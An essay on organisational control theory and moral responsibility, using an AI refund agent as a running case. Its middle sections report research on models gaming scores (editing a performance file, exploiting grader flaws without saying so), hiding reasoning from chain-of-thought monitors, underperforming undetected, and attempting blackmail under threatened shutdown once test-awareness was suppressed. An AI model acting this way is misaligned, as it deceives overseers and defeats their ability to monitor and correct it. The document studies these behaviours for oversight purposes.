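Together, the four factors explained 49 per cent of the variation in pay schemes (R² of 0.49). The F value, which is higher when the evidence for a factor is stronger, was 27.8 for programmability, 6.1 for behaviour measurement, 4.7 for the cost of measuring outcomes and 3.6 for uncertainty. The first three were significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but uncertainty was significant only at 10 per cent. The proportion of men on the sales staff and the price of the goods, which earlier researchers had linked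 to the level of pay, added almost nothing.

The four factors classified 45 of the 54 shops correctly (83 per cent), 12 more than guessing "salary" every time would have (33 shops, or 61 per cent). Guessing at random in proportion to the sizes of the two groups would have been right for 31 shops (57 per cent). Eisenhardt's text swaps these two baselines, but her table has them right. She tested the four factors on the same shops she had used to fit them, so they would probably do somewhat worse elsewhere.

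The strongest result supports programmability, the factor that came from Ouchi, and the weakest concerns risk, which economists had added. But the programmability result has another possible explanation. A shop assistant who spends half an hour helping someone choose a camera can influence whether they buy it, while one who only works the till has little influence on sales. Commission makes more sense where effort makes more difference to the result. With a small change to let effort count for more in some shops, the linear model would predict this too, without any reference to programmability. Eisenhardt's measures of service can't separate the two explanations.

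She also found that chains too small to run commissions cheaply tended to have shops where managers could easily watch their staff. She concluded that behaviour measurement and outcome-based rewards were substitutes, whereas Ouchi and Maguire had found the two kinds of control to be independent. The evidence for her conclusion is thin, because small firms tend to have small shops with few staff, where a manager can see everyone whether or not the owner ever considered commission. Her measures also capture how easily managers could watch their staff, which may differ from how much they did.

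Eisenhardt sorted pay schemes into two types, which made it harder to see when shops used both kinds of control. Most of the schemes she counted as outcome control combined a salary with commission, and the commission could be as little as 30 per cent of total pay. Pay was also the only control she recorded. A manager who pays everyone a salary can still use outcome control by checking the sales figures and dismissing the worst seller.

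Eisenhardt acknowledges the "obvious problems" of generalising from one study in a narrow setting. Because she studied one kind of job in one shopping centre, she could not test whether employers turn to clan control when other controls fail. She also showed only which schemes shops used, and cited competition as a reason to think those schemes were efficient. The shops that paid commission did so even though their assistants neither chose nor priced the goods, which led her to remark that responsibility need not match controllability.

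### Later evidence

Eisenhardt's 1989 review set out the theory in ten propositions, some of which go beyond her shop study. Principals who dislike risk should prefer to pay for outcomes, since that passes some of the risk to the agent. Long relationships should favour behaviour control, because the principal learns how to judge the agent. The review covers hidden ability as well as hidden effort. For example, a scientist may claim experience in a speciality that the employer can't assess. Economists call this problem adverse selection.

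The studies she reviewed mostly supported the theory. Anderson studied how electronics firms chose between their own sales staff and independent representatives, whom she treated as working under outcome control. The firms tended to use their own staff when individual results were hard to measure, for instance because people sold in teams. In a laboratory experiment, Conlon and Parks varied whether principals could monitor their agents. Principals who could monitor made less use of performance-based pay. This is better evidence of substitution than the shopping centre study, because the experimenters decided who could monitor, so firm size could not have produced the result. Conlon and Parks, and Eisenhardt in a second study of retailers, also found that tradition affected pay, so employers seem to follow custom as well as efficiency.

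Eisenhardt notes that this kind of research assumes principals choose the most efficient contract and doesn't test whether they do. She also criticises researchers, including herself, for treating contracts as either behaviour-based or outcome-based. Real contracts lie on a continuum, and a senior manager may have a salary, stock options and hopes of promotion. The sociologist Charles Perrow had a more basic objection, that agency theory focuses on agents who cheat and neglects principals who exploit them. This criticism applies to the linear model, where the owner lowers the salary until the assistant is barely willing to work and keeps the entire surplus. Eisenhardt thinks agency theory gives a valid but partial view, and recommends using it alongside other theories.

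Her shop study examined which controls employers choose. *Organizational Controls and Performance Outcomes* (Sihag and Rijsdijk, 2018) combines 120 samples from 108 studies, with about 23,800 observations in all, to test whether controls go with better performance. After correction for measurement error, the average correlations with performance were 0.24 for outcome control, 0.26 for behaviour control and 0.32 for clan control. These correlations are modest, since 0.24 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in performance and 0.32 for about 10 per cent.

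The effects also varied widely between settings. For outcome control, the estimated range was −0.22 to 0.61, so in some settings more outcome control probably goes with worse performance. The ranges for the other two controls also included negative values. Most of the studies relied on people's own reports of performance, but the few that used company records did not give significantly different results.

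Clan control's lead is surprising if managers fall back on it when they can measure nothing else. Sihag and Rijsdijk suggest that shared values motivate people from within, while rules and targets rely on outside rewards. Alternatively, success may raise scores on the measures of clan control. For one measure, people were asked whether their team had a strong community feeling, and those on a successful project may be more inclined to say yes. Studies that followed organisations over time gave similar correlations, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

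Sihag and Rijsdijk also conclude that the three controls are complements, meaning that each makes the others more effective. Few of the studies had tested this directly, so Sihag and Rijsdijk inferred it. They estimated the direct effect of each control with the others held constant, which for outcome control was 0.10. They then added the effects of the other two controls, each weighted by its correlation with outcome control, which raised the total to 0.234. They took the larger total as a sign that the controls reinforce one another.

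That inference doesn't hold, because the total will exceed the direct effect whenever managers tend to use several controls together and each of them helps. People who carry umbrellas may also tend to wear raincoats, and both keep them dry, so the two would pass this test as complements even though each makes the other less necessary. The figures show that organisations commonly combine controls, but not whether adding a second control makes the first work better. Combining controls is still hard to square with the idea that a manager picks one from a table.

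The comparison between kinds of work is more useful for judging Ouchi and Eisenhardt. Behaviour control correlated with performance at 0.30 in information systems development and 0.29 in sales, but only 0.11 in new product development and 0.12 in human resource management. Sihag and Rijsdijk attribute the difference to more routine procedures in the first two, and the theory would predict such a difference if they are right about the work. Software developers might dispute that their work is more routine, and the figures for product development and human resources come from only eight and five samples respectively. The correlation for outcome control did not differ significantly between kinds of work. The studies lacked the data to test directly whether each control works better where managers know the right steps, can see people take them or can measure the results.

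## Internal processing, visible conduct and outcomes of an AI model

A human worker's behaviour is what someone nearby could see. Ouchi's warehouse foreman watched what his packers did and sometimes asked them why, but he supervised them without access to their thoughts. When an AI model does the work, "behaviour control" becomes ambiguous. It can mean control of visible conduct, such as opening the right order, applying a policy clause and requesting a payment, or control of the internal processing that led to that conduct. A retailer that delegates refunds to an AI agent could therefore try to control the processing, the conduct or the outcomes.

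Ouchi's tin-can plant allows some control of processing, because the person in charge watches "the workings of the machines" as well as the employees. This is useful because an engineer knows what each part of a canning machine should be doing at each moment. Anyone who has a model's weights can record every number the model calculates, which is a fuller record than any factory keeps of its machines. But nobody knows what most of those numbers should be when the model makes a correct decision about a refund, so there is no standard to check them against.

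### Knowing the task and knowing the model

When a model does the work, Ouchi's "knowledge of the transformation process" can mean knowing how the task is done or knowing how the model computes. A retailer that uses an AI agent for refund claims knows exactly how to decide a claim, because it wrote the procedure, but it knows almost nothing about how the model computes. It can still compare the agent's visible steps with the procedure, as it would a clerk's, so an opaque model doesn't rule out behaviour control.

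People can also understand a model completely while understanding very little about its task. Suppose Ouchi's fashion boutique chose its dresses with a short decision tree based on colour, price and last year's sales. Anyone could follow the computation by hand, but nobody would know whether those steps lead to good buying. The boutique would still have to judge the choices by the sales figures.

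Even if the required procedure is perfect, checking that the AI agent followed it doesn't show that the steps determined its decision. The agent might decide to refuse a claim because the customer's message sounds angry, then open the order and quote the correct clause. Clerks do this too. The log would contain every required step, though none of them affected the decision. The retailer can test for this by submitting the same claim in polite and angry versions, or with different delivery dates, and seeing which changes alter the decision.

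### From weights to effects

Someone could observe or change a refund decision at several layers between the model's weights and the customer's bank account. Activations, the second layer in the table, are the numbers the model calculates from its weights and a particular input.

| Layer | What someone can observe | What someone can change | How reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every number, for whoever holds the model | Any number, usually through further training | The numbers are exact but mostly unexplained, and changes can have unintended side effects |
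| Activations | Every number, while the model runs | Particular patterns, which researchers can add, remove or swap | Readings identify some concepts; edits work in some cases and fail in others |
| Chain of thought | The text, if the developer shows it | Content and style, through instructions or training | Often informative, but can omit what mattered |
| Tool calls | Every request and every result | Which tools exist and which requests go through | Exact about what the AI agent did, but not about why |
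| Outputs | Every message | The message, which software or an employee can edit or hold back | Exact about the wording; someone must still check whether it is right |
| Effects | Whatever someone measures or reports | Some of them, by paying or apologising later | Often late and incomplete |

A retailer that rents access to a model usually has no access to the first two layers, and some developers show only a summary of the chain of thought. From the tool calls onwards, the retailer is better placed than the developer to see what happens, because the requests pass through its software and customers complain to its staff. Changes to the weights are also imprecise. A developer who retrains the model to stop it refusing claims for kettles may cause it to approve too many claims for toasters.

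Tool calls are the easiest layer to check, but a single call may show little. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, which exposed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access and, among other remedies, began monitoring whole sequences of actions. In the refund case, four payments of 45 euros to one customer might each look proper under a 50-euro limit, but together they make up a 180-euro refund for a single order, which an employee should have handled.

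### Why nobody can check the processing directly

The size of the computation rules out checking it operation by operation. Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, which are the weights it uses for each token. (Many large models use only some of their weights at a time.) Each active weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the model performs about 98 billion operations per token. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a person who checked one operation a second, without sleeping, would need

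98,000,000,000 / 31,600,000 ≈ 3,100 years

to check a single token. If a refund decision took 500 tokens, the check would last about one and a half million years. The estimate is on the low side, because it leaves out the operations by which the model looks back at earlier tokens.

Even someone with time to read every multiplication in a model's computation would learn very little, since no single multiplication corresponds to a reason for refusing a claim. But people may still be able to understand the computation through a summary. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and a thermometer summarises their motion in one number that predicts quite well whether a puddle will freeze. Accounts also summarise a company's transactions. A summary can leave out nearly everything and still be faithful if it keeps what matters for the question and if changing the thing it describes changes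 the result as expected. Experiments are needed to find out whether such summaries exist for a large model.

### How much researchers can read

Researchers have several partial methods for studying a model's internal processing. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one chosen concept in the model's activations. It takes little compute, but it may pick up information that the model never uses. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features without anyone choosing the concepts in advance, but researchers must then work out what each feature means. An attribution graph is a diagram of how these features led to one particular output.

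*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) used attribution graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model incorrectly described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. But the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

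Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, went further with a cheaper method, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each token a model keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. The team wanted to know which words a given list inclines the model to say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the list would alter the final layer's lists at that token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to remove whatever was peculiar to one context. The result is a matrix J for each layer, and they read an activation h with the formula

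scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Multiplying h by J converts the activation into the form used by the final layer, and "norm" rescales the result. The model's matrix W then gives a score to every word or word fragment in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. The highest-scoring words are the reading. The team call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix like J.

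In one test, the model had to complete a sentence giving the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" pattern for the "ant" pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The swaps are better evidence than the readings alone, because the pattern could have been present without affecting the answer.

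The lens covers a small part of the activations. Typically about 25 of its word patterns were active at once, and together they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings were mostly noise. But the part that the lens covers had a large effect on the model's answers for its size. The researchers took the patterns for intermediate concepts, such as the country in a question about its capital, and split each into the part that the lens could express and the remainder. Swapping the first part, which made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent once the researchers stopped the change from feeding back into the patterns that the lens reads.

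Other processing bypasses those patterns. When the team swapped the "Spanish" pattern for the "French" one as the model read a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Suppressing the strongest word patterns reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions with a hidden intermediate step, but hardly affected performance on sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions.

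The lens may or may not show how a model reached a refund decision. Weighing an ambiguous policy clause against a photograph looks like the kind of reasoning it can reveal. Sorting a routine claim for a broken kettle looks more like sentiment classification, and the lens might show nothing that explains the result. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will use the patterns they can read. They also acknowledge that the lens finds only concepts with a one-token name, that some readings make no sense to them, and that it doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. A reading of "refund", "late" and "policy", for example, would not show whether the model took the claim or the delivery to be late.

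Even so, the method can produce important findings. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained it. As the model wrote the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, whose weights outsiders can't examine. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which shows that the technique works outside Anthropic's models but doesn't check the main results.

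### What a chain of thought reveals

A chain of thought is much easier to read than activations, and reading one is like the foreman asking a packer why he was working in a certain way. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls the text faithful to the extent that its steps correspond to the mechanism that produced the answer. Researchers can't observe that mechanism directly, so they mostly look for cases where the text is inconsistent with the model's behaviour.

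In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The team also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent.

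A chain of thought can contain sound reasoning and still leave out the influence that decided the answer, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of what Claude wrote was false. Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* used ordinary test questions without hints, and found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others but still not entirely so. One sign of unfaithfulness was a model using different lines of reasoning to defend the same answer to two contradictory questions. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another approach, in which researchers cut a Claude model's chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after such changes, the model probably didn't rely much on the text to reach it.

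*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues that the text is nevertheless worth monitoring. A model can do only so much computation between one token and the next, so on a sufficiently hard task it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The lens experiments support this. Suppressing the word patterns harmed the model's performance on school mathematics much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. The argument is weaker for easy tasks, including many refund claims, because the model can do them without the text. The paper also calls the opportunity for monitoring fragile, because changes in training or design could remove it. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and several of his colleagues co-wrote the paper, as Gizmodo noted.

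Their caution now looks justified. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The finding was reassuring because a model that can't control its chain of thought is less able to hide anything in it. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new model GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast puts the scores for this kind of control at 16.1 per cent for Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra and calls the rise an improvement, but it is a setback for anyone who relies on the chain of thought as evidence.

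OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company measured the decline. A second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task. OpenAI gave it only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answers, or everything. The score in effect multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent therefore scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

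Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of text. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed where Astra wrote more, but some of it remained even in longer texts. On certain health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the opinion. An AI agent that gives in to insistent customers could likewise leave a chain of thought that looks independent of their insistence.

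Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but not always for encouraging reasons. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid the figures less skilfully. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra. OpenAI also found that, without written reasoning, Astra can do far more than earlier models could. When the company instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks.

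OpenAI released Astra partly because the company's tests found it better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This comparison would be stronger if monitorability had stayed the same, because a monitor that misses more misbehaviour also raises fewer flags. Astra evaded monitoring mainly when OpenAI told it to, and the company found no sign that it hides coded reasoning inside ordinary text.

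The architecture of future models could make their reasoning even harder to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts whom Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about competitors taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps at all. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but it hasn't yet established what does.

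### Why grading the reasoning can spoil it

Penalising a model for writing bad reasons in its chain of thought may not stop it from acting on them, because the penalty depends only on the text. Suppose a grader penalises the refund agent whenever it writes that it will refuse a claim because refusing is cheaper. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer refusing claims on that ground, or by continuing to do so without writing the reason down. Both earn the same score, so training may strengthen either. If it strengthens the second, those refusals continue and the retailer loses the evidence that would have revealed them.

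*Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, a report by OpenAI, describes grading a model's chain of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL) as one of the clearest risks to monitorability. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that strengthens whatever earns a high score. OpenAI's stated practice is to keep the chain of thought away from the automated graders that assign these scores, but in some of the training of recent models, the graders accidentally saw it. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, written by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation outside OpenAI, after discussions with OpenAI staff, mostly agrees with the company's analysis of whether the mistake did damage.

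Keeping the graders away doesn't seem to be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant grading of this kind affected Astra, yet Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning. The increase went together with its growing ability to act without written reasoning. A developer can therefore avoid the obvious mistake and still end up with a less informative text. (Training that rewards correct steps as well as correct answers raises related problems.)

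### Inspecting, predicting and controlling

Inspecting a model's internal processing doesn't guarantee that people can predict its conduct. Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. As it read the prompt, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that it had recognised a test. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 per cent. Inspection had revealed something that the record of conduct did not show, but nobody could have predicted from the words alone whether, or how often, suppressing these patterns would lead to blackmail.

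If monthly audits show that the AI agent wrongly refuses about 3 per cent of claims, the retailer can forecast next month's rate without inspecting the model, as long as the claims stay similar. But the retailer can't tell from the forecast which customers will be wrongly refused or how to reduce their number.

Control is possible without either. For example, the retailer's payment software enforces the cap on refunds whatever the model outputs. The lens experiments show a less dependable kind of control, over the processing itself. When the researchers changed an intermediate concept, they usually got the answer they expected, but on their larger models this failed for 30 per cent of the questions. The failure rate would have to be far lower before anyone could correct refund decisions this way.

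Developers have begun to combine these abilities. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI uses classifiers that watch a model's internal state alongside monitors that read its chain of thought. Suspicious cases go to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. If staff then stop a task, they control the model's conduct based on a partial inspection, without having to correct the processing that caused the alarm. A company may therefore be able to answer for what its AI agent was allowed to do even when it can't explain a particular refusal.

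### Models simple enough to control from the inside

Control of internal processing is realistic for some models, such as short decision trees, scoring systems that add a few points for each factor, and lists of rules. A retailer could use a list of rules that approves any claim under 50 euros if the order arrived within the last 30 days and the customer had made fewer than three claims that year, and sends all other claims to an employee. A manager can read the whole model in a minute and predict every decision it will make. If she changes the limit from three claims to four, she can say in advance which customers the change will affect.

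The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She objects to using an opaque model and then fitting a simpler one to explain it. She argues that the explanation can't be right in every case, because it would then be equivalent to the original model and nobody would need the original. If it matches the opaque model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a person reading the explanation for her own case can't tell whether it is one of those.

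Rudin also finds that simple models often do as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts, contrary to the common belief that accuracy requires complexity. In her best-known example, a list of three rules predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used. The rules used only age, sex and number of previous offences. Anyone can check such a list for mistakes and object to what it contains, such as a rule that treats young men differently from young women.

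Her argument applies less well when a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and attaches a blurred photograph, because no short list of rules can interpret that message. The retailer could use the large model to extract a few facts, such as the item, the kind of damage and when it happened, and use the list to decide the claim. It would then control how the claim is decided, but not how the message is interpreted. If the model recorded "broken on arrival" as "broken in use", a valid claim would be refused even though the list worked exactly as the retailer intended.

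A model that anyone can read may still contain a bad rule. The retailer may know that its list turns away everyone with three earlier claims, but not whether those customers are dishonest or live on a delivery route where parcels get dropped. To find out, it has to look at what happened to the parcels.

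## Whether responsibility requires control of internal processing

Some philosophers think that nobody is responsible for a result like the refusal of the kettle claim. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a result only if she had the relevant control over it.
2. For the results of an AI system, the relevant control is control of its internal processing.
3. Nobody has that control over a large model.
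4. Therefore nobody is responsible for the results of a large model.

The argument is valid as long as "responsible" means the same thing throughout, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. If premise 1 is about blame, the argument shows at most that nobody is to blame.

### Accepting the conclusion

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is the best-known defence of the conclusion. Matthias holds that a person is responsible only if she knows the facts surrounding her action and can freely choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating instructions make this possible by describing what the machine will do, so control passes from the manufacturer to the user. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode.

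Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine learns while in use. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the wait, because the system had been changing its own settings since installation. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible, and that in such cases nobody else has enough control to be held responsible instead.

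Matthias relies on prediction more than on inspection, so his argument doesn't quite match premise 2. He points out that people can't read what a neural network has learned, but they can test how it behaves. Learning during use is a worse problem because it makes earlier tests out of date. The weights of many large language models stay fixed during use, so these models are less like the lift. The retailer can test the same model that will later decide its claims, at least until the developer replaces it.

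Since Matthias also thinks society can't do without learning machines, he asks for new moral and legal practices to deal with the gap. Robert Sparrow drew the opposite conclusion in a 2007 article on autonomous weapons. He argued that armies should not use such a weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) call this response fatalism in *Artificial agents*.

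John Danaher (2022) accepts that some responsibility gaps exist but doesn't think they are always bad. When two patients need a hospital's only ventilator, someone has to make a tragic choice and carry the heavy burden of having made it. Danaher suggests that handing some of these choices to a machine could spare people that burden. The idea hardly applies to refunds, where nobody faces a tragic choice and the retailer would benefit from a gap at its customers' expense.

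Peter Königs (2022) asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to say more clearly when they occur and why they matter. He doubts that these gaps would have the bad consequences people fear. But in the refund case, a gap would have at least one bad consequence. The retailer saves money with each wrong refusal, so if it answered to nobody for them, it would have little reason to reduce them.

### Denying premise 3 or weakening premise 1

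Denying premise 3 would mean showing that someone does control the processing inside a large model, and existing methods fall far short of that. A more promising objection is that the retailer could have used a short list of rules that anyone can read, so it gave up control it could have kept. This may be a good reason to hold the retailer responsible, but it leaves premise 3 true. It bases responsibility on the choice of a model, so it counts against premise 2.

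Others question whether responsibility always depends on control. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) starts from the view that responsibility takes several forms. It can mean that an act expresses someone's character, that she can answer for the reasons behind it, or that others may hold her to account. The refusal of the kettle claim may express nothing about the head of customer service, but she can still explain why the retailer uses the AI agent, and she can correct the refusal.

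*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, also divides responsibility into several forms, but its conclusion is less comforting because a remedy for a gap in one form may leave gaps in the others. The four gaps are in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which means taking care beforehand that things go well. For example, a retailer that insures itself against wrong refusals can compensate every customer and still employ nobody who can explain a refusal or is trying to prevent the next one.

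*Responsibility beyond Control*, by Van de Poel and Sand, begins with the paradox that technology gives people more control over their surroundings but also creates risks they can hardly control. If responsibility shrank along with control, a company could reduce its responsibility by building a less controllable product. This is a strong reason not to apply premise 1 only to the moment when the harm occurs. But control still matters for blame, since it would be unfair to blame the head of customer service for a refusal she could never have influenced. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for blame, provided that "relevant control" can include control over something earlier or less direct than the processing.

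### Control of one's own mind and of others

Nobody controls a clerk's internal processing, including the clerk, any more than they control the model's. Premise 2 is still tempting because the model's processing is the last step before the refusal. It therefore seems to take the place of the clerk's judgement, which is where people look for the reason when a clerk refuses a claim.

If responsibility required control of internal processing, nobody would be responsible for anything. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of "guidance control" (1998) explains why the clerk can be responsible without such control. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) summarises the theory's two conditions. The mechanism that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation, must recognise and respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. Suppose the clerk refuses a claim because the photograph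 shows an undamaged kettle, but would have approved it if the photograph had shown a crack. She meets the first condition even though she knows nothing about her neurons.

A defender of premise 2 can reply that the clerk doesn't need to control her own processing, because she controls what she does by using it, and that the model's processing doesn't belong to the head of customer service in this way. This reply is correct but incomplete. Guidance control makes the head responsible for her own actions, such as choosing the AI agent and ignoring complaints about it, but something more has to connect those actions to the refusal.

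People regularly answer for others whose minds they don't control. A courier firm that sends out a driver it knows to be exhausted shares the blame if he crashes. Parents who leave matches with a four-year-old are to blame for the fire, although they didn't decide what the child would do with the matches. The owner of a dog that has bitten before is to blame if she lets it loose near a playground and it bites again. (Some laws also make employers and dog owners pay when they have done nothing wrong, but that is a matter of liability.)

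The dog is the closest comparison with an AI agent, because it can't explain itself and nobody expects its owner to follow what goes on in its brain. The owner knows roughly what it tends to do, and she controls where it goes and whether it wears a muzzle. The retailer likewise chooses which claims reach the AI agent and how much it may spend. Johannes Himmelreich argued similarly in 2019 that commanders do have control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and more generally that superiors can be responsible because they are in command.

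### Tracing a harm back to an earlier choice

Some people are responsible for harm they could no longer prevent when it happened. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he could have decided not to drive. Philosophers call this "tracing", because it traces responsibility for the crash back to an earlier choice. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks extend it to other people's choices, since someone who sabotages a car can be to blame when somebody else crashes it.

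They apply this to AI by distinguishing operators, who contribute directly to what a system does, from "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. In one of their examples, a factory machine injures a worker because safety officers and managers failed to put safety measures in place. The operators have an excuse, because these measures weren't their job, but the officers and managers are indirectly to blame. A self-driving car has no operator, but its engineers may still be to blame for a crash if they were negligent. In the refund case, the enablers include the developer and whoever at the retailer connected the model to the payment system.

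Matthias concedes some of this in his footnotes. He says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate point. He also discusses a system for diagnosing lung cancer whose programmers made it more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a cancer. They influenced how often the system would make each kind of mistake, even though they didn't control any single diagnosis.

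Matthias thinks such influence doesn't help with the question of responsibility, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. He is right that we can't determine from a low error rate whom to blame for one executive's wait. But if a developer can choose between a system that wrongly refuses 3 per cent of claims and one that wrongly refuses 1 per cent, it can be responsible for the difference, even if nobody could have predicted which customers would suffer from it.

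Tracing works only if the earlier choice was faulty and the person could have foreseen where it might lead. The drunk driver could have foreseen the danger because he knew what alcohol does. But if a retailer chose its AI agent carefully and had no reason to expect a certain kind of failure, we can't blame the retailer for that failure by tracing it back to the choice.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and claim that responsibility gaps can't exist. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do something impossible, so the definition contradicts itself. This argument may rule out gaps as they define them, but it doesn't rule out the cases Matthias describes, in which nobody has enough control to take responsibility.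 He doesn't add that blame would be fitting, so these cases involve no contradiction.

More usefully, they propose looking for "control gaps". An AI system has a control gap if it lacks the control it ought to have, and so exposes people to unacceptable risk. Its enablers then have a duty to close the gap, and others can check, before any harm occurs, whether they have done so. People still have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), also by Veluwenkamp, keeps the idea of a responsibility gap but divides it into separate problems of knowledge and control.

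### Meaningful human control

Debates about autonomous weapons also produced the idea of "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, asked what kind of control would avoid unreasonable risks and ensure that "human responsibility will not evaporate". They adapted guidance control to systems made up of people and machines. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, state the resulting conditions:

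- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or interacts with the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of it, to which its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects can be traced back.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to the way the mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature but doesn't react to humidity. The retailer's AI agent should likewise react to a photograph of a cracked kettle and not to the customer's spelling. The retailer can test this by varying one detail of a claim at a time, without seeing inside the model.

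The tracing condition is about present understanding, whereas the drunk driver's case is about a past choice. The condition would bring back premise 2 if "technical understanding" meant understanding the model's internal processing. But in the example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a person supervises an automated vehicle without understanding traffic rules, so she doesn't know how the vehicle should behave. For refunds, a sufficient understanding might cover the policy, the kinds of claim the AI agent handles badly and the damage it could do with its tools.

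Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that a person's responsibility should match both her authority and her ability to control the system. Suppose the retailer makes an employee review 600 proposed refunds an hour. She has the authority to reject any of them but only six seconds to look at each. If she is blamed for a mistake, she is held responsible despite having little control, while the person who set the pace is not.

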